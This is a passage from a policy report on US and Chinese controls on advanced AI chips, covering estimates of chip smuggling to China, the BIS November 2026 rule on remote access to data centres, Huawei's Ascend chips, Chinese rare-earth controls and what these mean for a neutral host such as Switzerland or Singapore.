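Epoch AI used both methods. For diversion, it discounted the 282,000 H100-equivalents for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have reached China. It then assumed that investigators and journalists had detected between 10% and 80% of the trade, most likely around 25%. This gave a central estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. For the Chinese market, it multiplied the likely number of dealers by their likely sales and added an allowance for chips that bypassed dealers, which gave 700,000. It combined the two into an overall estimate of 660,000.

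| Estimate | Period | Central figure, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three ranges overlap, but the estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's market estimate borrowed much of the CNAS method, so an error in CNAS's assumptions could affect all three. Epoch AI's diversion estimate depends most on the detection rate. The known cases would cover most of the trade if that rate were 80%, but only a small sample of it if the rate were 10%. Epoch AI says there is not enough evidence to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

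Customs records offer a partly separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Exporters in Malaysia had good reason to hide such shipments, while Chinese importers would have had little, since the shipments were legal in China. Customs offices can also classify the same goods differently, which may explain some of the gap.

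Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, and it does not include a figure for how much of the smuggling involved Singapore. Some traders in Singapore have been accused of taking part in cases there, but the published estimates are not enough to tell whether the country was a major route or a minor one that was well policed.

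### From private traders to a public facility

BIS treats diversion as a reason to restrict whole countries. Does the record also show that chips would be diverted from a guarded and inspected public facility in a neutral state?

A public computing centre seems less likely to divert chips than the buyers in the Singapore fraud case, who allegedly planned from the start to pass the servers on. Those buyers had an obvious motive, since smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. A public centre earns nothing from resale, and its users would notice if a large part of the machine disappeared. None of the 12 cases in Epoch AI's list involves a public research facility. This is only mild evidence, because such facilities own a small share of the world's AI chips and may attract less scrutiny, but it suggests that traders and brokers have been the easier route.

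A sceptic would point to the inspections that apparently failed in the Super Micro case. The accused allegedly set out thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of the real ones, to deceive the company's compliance staff. CFO Dive also describes an allegation that someone used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers between servers to pass a Commerce Department inspection. If these allegations are true, neither an internal audit nor a government visit stopped the diversion. One of the accused had co-founded the supplier, so the scheme also had help from someone the controls relied on. A public facility would have insiders too, and it would depend on suppliers and shippers before its guards saw the chips.

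The sceptic's evidence mainly shows the limits of occasional visits. An inspector who looks at labels can mistake a replica for a server, but a replica cannot run a computing job. Inspectors who stayed on site, followed the chips from delivery to disposal and regularly tested them in operation would be much harder to fool, and checks built into the chips could help confirm their location. Nobody has tried this at a frontier-scale site in a neutral state, so the Singapore cases cannot show how well it would work. On balance, the cases are weak evidence that such a facility would lose its chips, and much better evidence that a buyer's declaration and a single inspection are not enough.

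However, guards and inventories would not control who uses the chips remotely. A facility could account for all its chips and still rent them to a customer the United States wanted to exclude.

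## US rules from the dropped quotas to the November 2026 licences

After BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, US export rules still generally allowed a Chinese company to rent Nvidia chips in Singapore or Zurich, but it needed a licence to buy them there. On 19 November 2026, BIS closed most of this gap with a new rule and stopped treating Switzerland and Singapore equally.

### Eighteen months of non-enforcement

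BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster notes that the decision came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. BIS did not settle what the replacement would contain, and the old text stayed in the regulations. A promise not to enforce a rule is weaker than a repeal, because the government can withdraw the promise without writing a new rule. A Swiss university that ordered 5,000 H100s in the summer of 2025 still formally needed a licence, although BIS had said it would not enforce that requirement.

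The announcement also left it unclear whether BIS was still enforcing older restrictions. One was the October 2023 licence requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, which overlapped with the worldwide requirement introduced by the AI Diffusion Rule.

On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that the licence requirement had remained in force for chips meant for a company that has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent does. Crowell & Moring explain that this requirement applies everywhere outside the United States. BIS had stopped enforcing only the licence requirements that depended on a chip's destination, and only for deals that involved no such company. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Zurich had therefore needed a licence throughout, unless an exception applied, while a Swiss-owned company there had not.

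Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 countries in D:5 as of January 2025, including China, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Cambodia and Venezuela. In practice the guidance mattered mainly for Chinese companies, which had been building up their computing power in South-East Asia. It did not close the rental gap, so a Chinese subsidiary that needed a licence to buy eight H100s could generally rent thousands from a neighbouring data centre without one.

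### How the November rule came about

BIS released its replacement on 16 November 2026. The Federal Register published it three days later as 91 FR 74970, and it took effect the same day. The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

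The rule came while Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was under investigation for diversion.

Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue the 132-page rule without prior notice, and it did not ask for public comments before the rule took effect. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027, so some details may still change. The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used "AI", because an executive order changed the government's terminology.

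BIS describes its new control on data centres as a logical extension of its existing controls. It already required a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company abroad, and renting the same chips gives the company the same computing power. BIS believes that this computing power could be used to train and run models that help China's military and intelligence services, for example in designing weapons or in cyber-espionage.

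### The data-centre control

A supplier now needs a licence to ship controlled AI chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to or for companies based in a D:5 country or Macau. Companies based elsewhere also count if their ultimate parent is in one of those places. BIS applies the control to data centres "wherever located", although Johnson describes it as covering data centres in arms-embargoed countries.

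An H100 has a score of 15,832 TPP, which gives:

757 × 15,832 = 11,984,824 TPP

758 × 15,832 = 12,000,656 TPP

The 758th H100 therefore exceeds the limit. If each server holds eight chips, the 95th server exceeds it. Fewer of the newer chips would be enough, about 330 of Nvidia's B200s or 200 of its GB300s at the conversion rates CSIS used for the old quotas. Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72, so the third rack would exceed the limit.

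The limit is the same for data centres of every size. DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, with about 280,000 H100-equivalents, could provide Chinese companies with less than 0.3% of its computing power before the control applied.

This is far too little computing to train a frontier model. At 40% of peak speed, 757 H100s would need more than ten years to complete 10²⁶ operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for such a model. The same chips could train a model like the larger version of Apertus in about eight months. But BIS was also concerned about companies running advanced models, which takes much less computing than training them.

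TPP measures a chip's speed, not how long a customer uses it. On its face, the rule would apply to a Chinese company that rented 800 H100s for a week but not to one that rented 700 all year, although the 700 would do far more work. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies consider commenting on the threshold and on the method of adding up computing power.

BIS also anticipated that operators might divide a customer's chips among several buildings. It counts "linked data centers" together if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two linked sites that each provided Chinese companies with 400 H100s would together reach about 12.7 million TPP and need a licence.

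Chips at unconnected sites do not seem to be counted together, so a Chinese company could perhaps rent 700 chips at each of ten such sites without triggering the requirement. It would struggle to train one large model that way, because training requires the chips to exchange data constantly, but it could use them to run finished models.

The control also covers chips already in place. If a data centre starts providing more than the limit after its chips arrive, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original purchase. A bank that takes over an insolvent data centre is one example.

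The Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS could provide Chinese companies with up to about 7% of Alps without a licence. Chinese universities may also count towards that share, because BIS refers in some places to "companies" and in others to any "entity" based in the listed countries.

US rules normally exempt a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value, but the data-centre control has no such exemption. Morrison Foerster calls it a "see-through" provision because an American chip remains controlled after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server. A Swiss server maker could not avoid the control by arguing, as Switzerland did during the Cold War, that the finished product was Swiss.

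BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, because it does not consider them a comparable security threat. It will review licence applications case by case, so a data centre that applies for a licence to serve Chinese companies cannot assume either approval or refusal.

Data centres that exceeded the limit before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue the service. Applying by then is not enough. BIS warned that those without a licence would "face future export restrictions", which could block their next delivery of chips. An operator that does not expect a decision in time could reduce its service to Chinese customers to below the limit or stop serving them. Some shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day grace period.

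### The break with the 2009 position

BIS gave the opinion in 2009 that cloud computing fell outside its regulations, which matched its view of software on American servers. A foreign customer's remote use of a program did not count as an export if the customer could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

BIS attached the licence requirement to the shipment of the chips and to later changes in their use, because it could already control a change of use within a foreign country as a type of transfer. It did not declare that logging in to a Geneva server from Shanghai is an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from Wiley Rein, concludes that the rule materially narrows BIS's earlier position but does not entirely overturn it.

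Data centres that accepted Chinese customers before November 2026 could point to the old opinion, in which BIS had told the industry for 17 years that such services were outside its rules. BIS nevertheless makes several claims in the new rule about the legal status of these earlier projects, and Morrison Foerster calls the claims contestable. This may be why the warning to existing data centres concerns future exports and not past conduct.

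Chips that stay in the United States are not exported, so the control does not cover them. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, point out that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The company could therefore use thousands of chips in Virginia without a licence, while a Swiss data centre would need one to offer it the same number. The security argument for this difference is that American officials can inspect a site in Virginia and obtain court orders against it. But the difference also means that data centres in third countries bear the whole burden of the rule.

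### Licences for five countries

The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of those countries. According to Johnson, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that all five presented a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. BIS also abolished the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement and restored the earlier requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

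The exemption for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States depends on monthly reports, according to Stan. Morrison Foerster says the exporter or other party making the transfer must file them. BIS's summary of the exemption contains no ceiling like the AI Diffusion Rule's 7% limit. An American cloud company may therefore be freer to expand in Singapore than it would have been under the quotas, while a Singaporean competitor needs a licence even for a small order.

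BIS seems to have removed the small-order exception along with the quotas. Morrison Foerster says BIS removed several of the AI Diffusion Rule's exceptions but kept the one for manufacturing chips. BIS also removed the control category for model weights. Singapore's national supercomputing centre would probably now need a licence even to replace its 320 H100s.

The commerce secretary may add countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. Switzerland will therefore stay free of the destination licence only as long as the US government sees little risk of diversion there.

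### Switzerland and Singapore compared

Switzerland and Singapore had much the same access to AI chips before January 2025, and the quotas would have restricted both equally. The table shows who needed a licence to buy H100s in each period, assuming the buyer does not rent them to Chinese companies.

| Buyer and order | Before January 2025 | Under the quotas, had BIS enforced them | Since 19 November 2026 |
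|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss institute, 1,000 chips | No licence | No licence, as a small order | No licence |
| Singaporean institute, 1,000 chips | No licence | No licence, as a small order | Licence |
| Swiss institute, 10,000 chips | No licence | Licence, counted against the quota | No licence |
| Singaporean institute, 10,000 chips | No licence | Licence, counted against the quota | Licence |
| American company in Singapore, 10,000 chips | No licence | Licence or validated status | No licence, with monthly reports |
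| Chinese company's subsidiary in either country | Licence since late 2023 | Licence | Licence |

A Swiss buyer with no Chinese customers is in the same position as before January 2025. CSCS could buy a second machine the size of Alps without a licence, which it could not have done under the quotas.

Small buyers in Singapore are worse off than they would have been under the quotas, but the comparison is less clear for large ones. Under the quotas, BIS would have presumed approval for orders that needed a licence until Singapore reached 49,900 H100s, then refused any more. The new rule sets no national ceiling, so a large Singaporean project could receive more chips than the quota would have allowed, but only if BIS approved each licence.

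BIS chose the five countries for their risk of diversion, so neutrality does not explain the difference between Singapore and Switzerland. Singapore, unlike Switzerland, is a trading hub in a region where chips have allegedly disappeared.

The data-centre control applies equally to both countries. Before 19 November, a locally owned company in either country could generally buy 1,000 H100s and rent them all to a Chinese company without a licence. Its supplier now needs a licence. For a facility that the United States and China would use jointly, this requirement matters more than Switzerland's advantage in the table.

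### Singapore asks for "trusted access"

Singapore's government did not openly protest. On 17 November, its trade and digital ministries said jointly that they were studying the measure and talking to affected companies and US authorities, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, reports that Singapore wanted legitimate businesses to keep their access to the chips.

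After a summit in Manila, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore could help the United States check how companies used AI chips there, and would act firmly against any that exploited Singapore to get around export controls (Tham, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, 2026). By the next day, the two governments had agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued access to advanced American technology (CNA, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*, 2026).

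"Trusted access" could mean faster licences or a list of approved buyers, in return for more checks. Austria accepted a similar exchange in the 1980s, when it tightened its controls to protect its supply of American technology.

Checking how companies use chips would need more information than checking where the chips are. An inspector can count servers without learning who rents them, but enforcing the 12 million TPP limit would require customer records and perhaps details of the work. Singapore could use that information to show that its data centres were following the rule. But a foreign government would also learn about the data centres' customers, which Chinese companies might find unacceptable even for lawful work below the limit.

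### Penalties for tolerating evasion

BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new chip licence requirements or a lower standing in its control system. This puts pressure on governments that have no legal duty to enforce American controls. BIS may also put foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily prohibit exports to them.

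Singapore is already subject to the licence requirement, and BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List four days after the rule took effect. Switzerland has more to lose because it is still in A:5 and can import chips without a destination licence. Import restrictions could also hurt its exporters badly. The Swiss government could decline to adopt the American rule but would still have good reason to investigate a Swiss data centre suspected of breaking it.

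### Are these the right countries?

According to Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), the rule raises questions about the choice of countries, enforcement capacity and the cost of compliance.

Trade data support at least part of the list. According to Nanos and colleagues, the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so servers that pass through a third country would create such a gap. The figures also include ordinary servers, which need no licence. But the units traded through Indonesia and Malaysia have an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which Nanos and colleagues consider a sign of AI servers.

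That is reasonable evidence for including Indonesia and Malaysia, though customs data do not show which chips a server contains. The Singapore fraud case and the Megaspeed investigation help explain why BIS included Singapore. Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain, because the four largest alleged diversion cases all ran through South-East Asia.

Listing countries also encourages smugglers to move to unlisted ones. The commerce secretary can add those countries later, but only after someone notices the new route. The AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licences would have avoided this problem, but would also have restricted countries where BIS had reported no diversion, such as Switzerland.

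### Enforcement through suppliers

Rented computing is harder to police than shipments because the customer never receives any goods. BIS expects data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers and anyone in a D:5 country or Macau who directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. Megaspeed's ownership was still in doubt in 2026, two years after the Commerce Department began investigating the company. A data-centre operator in Geneva cannot compel a customer to produce documents, so it might have difficulty detecting a Chinese company that rented through a front company.

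Suppliers may refuse business that BIS's rule allows. Under the rule, a data centre can provide Chinese companies with 757 H100s without a licence. But Stan (2026), citing CNBC, reports in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that sellers of Nvidia chips began refusing to supply cloud companies that would rent any of the capacity to Chinese companies. Nvidia had refused only customers that rented more than half their chips to Chinese companies.

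Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries on the list. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order, and banks paused loans for related projects. Data-centre operators have been trying to sell chips they had bought to serve Chinese companies. According to Stan, thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips have gone on sale since the rule took effect, and the price of renting one has fallen about 7% in a month.

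Much of this reporting relies on unnamed sources, and it covers only the first two weeks. Some sellers may return once BIS has issued licences and answered questions about the rule. Until then, a data centre in a neutral state could be unable to buy chips because it has one Chinese customer, even if it stays well below the legal limit.

### Chip controls before Congress

Congress may add to these controls. Nanos and colleagues write that Congress is seriously concerned about chip smuggling and Chinese access to chips, and they expect further legislation. They name two bills. The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) would give BIS explicit authority over remote access to controlled technology, and MATCH deals with chipmaking equipment.

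With that authority, BIS could regulate a Chinese company's use of a foreign data centre directly, without having to identify a shipment or a change in the chips' use. It would have a firmer legal basis for departing from its 2009 opinion and could write broader rules than the one it issued in November. Foreign governments would also find it harder to negotiate away restrictions that Congress wrote into law, because BIS can amend its own rules but not a statute.

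## Chinese chips and China's own export controls

A neutral host that could not accept American terms for Nvidia's chips might turn to China, where Huawei designs the leading domestic AI chips, called Ascend. By late 2026 Huawei was bidding for foreign government contracts, although it had few chips to spare.

### What Huawei can supply

Huawei plans two more generations of Ascend chips by 2028, each with twice the computing power of the one before, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The table converts peak speeds from the makers' specifications and Huawei's 2025 roadmap into approximate TPP.

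| Chip | First sales | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | 12,800 | 0.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 2026 | 8,000 | 0.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 960 | 2027 (planned) | 16,000 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 15,832 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 36,000 | 2.3 |

The 910C has a higher TPP than its successor, the 950DT, because it joins two processors in one package. TPP understates the 950DT's value because the chip has faster memory, which often matters more than peak speed for running a trained model. But the 960 would not match the H100 until five years after Nvidia released it.

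Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips. Its SuperPod design will soon link as many as 100,000 in one cluster. A cluster of 100,000 950DTs would have the computing power of about 50,500 H100s, or 3.4% of Colossus 2. Running at 40% of peak speed, it could complete 10²⁶ operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for a frontier model, in about two months. This estimate may be too optimistic, because leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek still train largely on Nvidia chips and use domestic ones mainly to run trained models. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run models.

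Huawei does not publish its yearly output. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. Those chips would have the computing power of about 485,000 H100s, a third of Colossus 2's. China Money Network's *Huawei Chip Revenue Surges Despite American Export Controls* (2026) puts Huawei's expected chip revenue for 2026 at about $12 billion, up from $7.5 billion. The 2026 production and revenue figures are compatible if a chip sells for around $20,000, but neither is a count of chips delivered.

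Foreign buyers compete with Chinese ones for this supply. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. US controls have cut Huawei off from the newest memory made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The company recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT chip by 60%, telling customers that components were scarce.

By August 2026 nobody had confirmed a completed export of Ascend chips. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) describes a bid to supply 2,008 chips to the Egyptian government, which could become the first. Huawei offered 1,408 chips from the 950 series for training and 600 chips, possibly older 910Bs, for running models. If all 2,008 were 950DTs, the order would be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, less than a tenth the size of Switzerland's Alps supercomputer.

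The US State Department responded by trying to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. China's president, Xi Jinping, arrived in Cairo on 1 September. About a week later, Egypt was planning a $1 billion AI data centre with Nvidia technology and a target capacity of 200 megawatts, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Η Αίγυπτος θα κατασκευάσει κέντρο δεδομένων ΤΝ αξίας $1 δις* (2026). *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) presents this as an American success. The plan does not rule out Huawei's much smaller project. The episode suggests that a Chinese bid can help a host country even if it never buys the chips, because the bid can prompt a better American offer.

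### Why BIS claims a say over Huawei's chips

A host that bought from Huawei would still be subject to American rules. On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and warned companies everywhere that using certain Chinese AI chips could violate US export controls. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) lists the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples, but it also covers any other chip above the control threshold from a company based in China or another D:5 country. The 950 series came later, but its score of about 8,000 TPP is well above the main threshold of 4,800.

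BIS reaches this result in several steps:

1. Chinese designers probably used American software, or a factory probably made the chips with equipment derived from American technology. The foreign direct product rule then puts the chips under US jurisdiction, even if they never leave China.
2. The designer therefore probably needed a BIS licence to send its design files to the factory, and the factory needed one to send back the finished chips. Certain companies on the Entity List also need a licence to take part in such a transaction.
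3. Without those licences, the design or production of the chip probably broke US law.
4. General Prohibition 10, the rule against using or servicing illegally supplied items, then applies to anyone who knows of the violation. It also covers buying and financing the chips.

A foreign data centre operator that has read the BIS guidance would find it hard to claim that it did not know how Huawei's chips were made. BIS appears to have anticipated this defence. Its regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a "high probability", and the guidance uses the same phrase about the missing licences. Crowell & Moring describe the result as a presumption of a violation, which applies to American and foreign users alike.

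BIS first stated in a press release that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. Within days it changed this to a warning about the risks of using them. Under the new wording, a buyer could still show that a particular chip is lawful, and the guidance tells buyers to ask their supplier whether BIS authorised the chip's production. Huawei is unlikely to have such an authorisation for its leading AI chips, so the change probably makes little practical difference to potential customers. The penalties, which include imprisonment, fines and the loss of access to American exports, did not change. BIS exempts anyone who obtains a chip solely to test its technical capabilities.

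China's Ministry of Commerce objected even to the softer version. On 21 May it warned that anyone who implemented or helped implement the American measure could violate China's law against foreign sanctions. A Swiss cloud company that refused to install Ascends because of the BIS guidance might therefore face legal trouble in China, while one that installed them might lose its supply of Nvidia chips.

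The guidance creates a more basic problem for a shared US–Chinese facility, because American scientists and companies are plainly subject to US law and General Prohibition 10 covers using the chips as well as buying them. They would risk breaking the law by running experiments on an Ascend cluster in Geneva without BIS's authorisation, even if the Swiss government rejected the American claim over the chips.

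### Malaysia's two Ascend projects

Malaysia ran into these problems a week after BIS issued the guidance. On 19 May 2025 the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's main AI product by 2026. Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025) reports that Malaysia distanced itself from the announcement a day later and that Teo's office withdrew her remarks without explanation.

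The trade ministry then said that the government had not developed, supported or managed the project. It belonged to a private consortium led by the Malaysian company Skyvast, with Huawei and the Chinese chip-validation company Leadyo as partners. CRN Asia's *Skyvast's US$160 million AI infrastructure project draws govt clarification* puts the processor budget at $60 million. Reports differ on whether the 3,000 units were chips or whole servers, but that budget works out to $20,000 each, so they were probably chips. *Full-Stack AI Infrastructure Not A Government Initiative, Says MITI* (Kamil, 2025) also reports that Huawei had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia.

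The ministry committed Malaysia to following "all applicable export control laws", without saying whether the BIS guidance was one of them. It also reaffirmed the country's "sovereign right" to set its own policies, according to The Star's *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that David Sacks, Donald Trump's adviser on AI, cited the withdrawn announcement as a reason to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule, arguing that a country short of American chips would buy Chinese ones.

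In September 2026 the Malaysian government was considering Huawei again, this time for its own national project worth 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million). *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that officials were leaning towards the 910C, one of the chips BIS had named. Choosing it would make Malaysia's government the first foreign one to openly pick Chinese AI chips over American ones. The government had not signed anything, and *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) reports that the number of chips was still unclear. If the whole budget went on chips at $20,000 each, it would buy about 24,700, equivalent to some 20,000 H100s. That would make a useful national computer, but one less than 2% the size of Colossus 2.

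The US rule of November 2026 has made the decision harder. Malaysian buyers now need a licence for Nvidia chips, which gives the government a better reason to buy from Huawei. But Malaysia also wants those licences, and BIS might be less willing to grant them to a country that had ignored its guidance. The government was cautious in its next move, urging data centres to cut ties with Megaspeed and six related companies after BIS put them on the Entity List, according to *US AI chip blacklist* (Goh, 2026).

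### Rare earths and the reach of Chinese law

China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and many other products. Chip factories need them too, for example in the magnets that position silicon wafers inside lithography machines. In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and the requirement is still in force.

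In October 2025 the Ministry of Commerce added five more elements to its export controls and claimed authority over certain goods made abroad. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to send a listed product from one foreign country to another if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of its value. Switzerland's threshold for foreign parts during the Cold War was far higher, at 10 to 15%. The Chinese rule also covered some products made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, much as the American foreign direct product rule covers chips made with American tools.

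The ministry would review applications case by case if the goods were for making processors at 14 nanometres or below, advanced memory chips, or the equipment that produces them, or if they were for AI research with potential military uses. Nvidia's current AI chips are all made at 14 nanometres or below. The rule could have delayed the factories and toolmakers that supplied a Geneva data centre, but it did not require the data centre itself to get Beijing's approval before switching on its servers.

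The provisions on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December 2025 but never did. After trade talks with Washington, China suspended the October measures until 10 November 2026. One day before the suspension was due to end, China extended it to 10 January 2027, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The extension also covers industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026).

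China made a similar extension for gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers also use. A 2024 notice generally banned their export to the United States. According to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), that ban is suspended until 27 January 2027, but the notice's ban on supplying American military users still applies.

Neutral states benefit from these suspensions without having negotiated them. Fitzgerald (2026), in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, describes the November extension as part of a truce between Washington and Beijing. A new tariff dispute could bring the rules back in January, and a Swiss buyer of chipmaking parts would have no say in the talks. For a facility that needs new hardware every year or two, a two-month extension is little help with planning.

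### China's case against American controls

Chinese officials accuse the United States of stretching national security to hold back a competitor, and of applying its law to business between other countries. They also say that American chip controls disrupt supply chains that everyone depends on. When China's October 2025 rules drew similar criticism, the Ministry of Commerce replied that export controls were not export bans and that it would approve eligible civilian applications. It added that the American control list had more than 3,000 items and the Chinese one about 900.

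Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, told Global Times that China's controls protect national security and help prevent greater international instability. BIS defends American controls in similar terms.

China's complaint about extraterritorial reach is hard to dismiss, since BIS claims authority over a Huawei chip that a Chinese factory makes and a Malaysian ministry buys. But China weakened its argument by writing a comparable claim into its October rules, and a neutral government could reasonably object to both. In practice, American rules already determine who can get Nvidia chips in third countries, while China has suspended its rules on foreign-made goods.

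### Manus, from Beijing to Singapore and back to independence

China has also claimed authority over Butterfly Effect, a company in Singapore that develops Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as web research on its own. Butterfly Effect began in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In 2025, after an investment round led by the American firm Benchmark, it closed its Chinese offices, dismissed employees and moved to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) says that re-incorporating there allowed the parent company to avoid American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI.

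Meta bought Manus in late December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities soon opened an investigation, and in January the Ministry of Commerce said it would check the deal against rules on export control, technology exports and overseas investment. In spring 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, ordered Meta to undo the purchase on national security grounds.

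Meta maintained that the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026), but it carried out the order. By June it had cut its operational and data links with Manus (Lee, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, 2026). In August Manus told some users that it would delete the data they had generated since the acquisition on 29 December. Manus is independent again, but *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (China Money Network, 2026) describes its ownership as unsettled, with the Chinese company Tencent possibly its largest shareholder.

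An American buyer and a Singapore-based seller reversed a completed deal because a Chinese agency told them to. Under the American headquarters test, a company can stop counting as Chinese if it and its ultimate parent move abroad. China evidently gave more weight to where Manus had developed its technology and recruited its staff. A start-up could therefore count as Singaporean under US rules and still need the Chinese government's approval.

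This is one case, and it concerned the sale of a company with recent Chinese roots, which an international institute founded in Geneva would not have. But if Chinese companies contributed technology or staff to the institute, Beijing might claim a say in what later happened to that technology, especially if an American organisation wanted to take it over.

### Selling H200s to China

The United States, meanwhile, has become more willing to sell directly to China. The case-by-case review that BIS introduced in January 2026 is open to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory that transfers less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 meets both limits, but its B200 is too powerful. An American laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the country, so chips made in Taiwan have to go to the United States first. Exporters must also list any remote users based in China or seven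 other places, including Russia and Iran.

The rule covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes denial of license applications for re-exports and for Chinese-owned companies in third countries. A company in Shanghai therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for its own facility there than for its subsidiary in Zurich.

This weakens the argument for restricting third countries. If BIS can accept the military risk of thousands of H200s going to Shanghai, it is harder to explain why a Chinese researcher using the same chips in Geneva should be worse. Swiss operators would keep possession of the machines and could cut off a customer, which an American exporter cannot do once the chips are in China.

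BIS could answer that direct sales give it more control, because it caps the total and knows the buyer from the start. A Chinese company renting in several countries would be harder to track. Third-country data centres may also contain B200s and newer chips that BIS would not let China buy under the January rule. These are good reasons to restrict the newest chips and to require records of who uses the others, but they do not justify treating an H200 in a well-supervised Swiss facility more strictly than one in Shanghai.

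The November data-centre control partly takes this into account, because BIS will also review those licence applications case by case. A host would still have to apply, but it would have a reasonable case for approval if it limited its Chinese users to H200-class chips and accepted the same customer checks as a buyer in China.

American permission may not be enough to sell chips to China either. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports that Chinese companies such as Huawei were overtaking Nvidia in their home market by June. The Chinese government has encouraged companies to buy domestic chips, so Nvidia's access to China depends on both governments.

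### Whose permission a host would need

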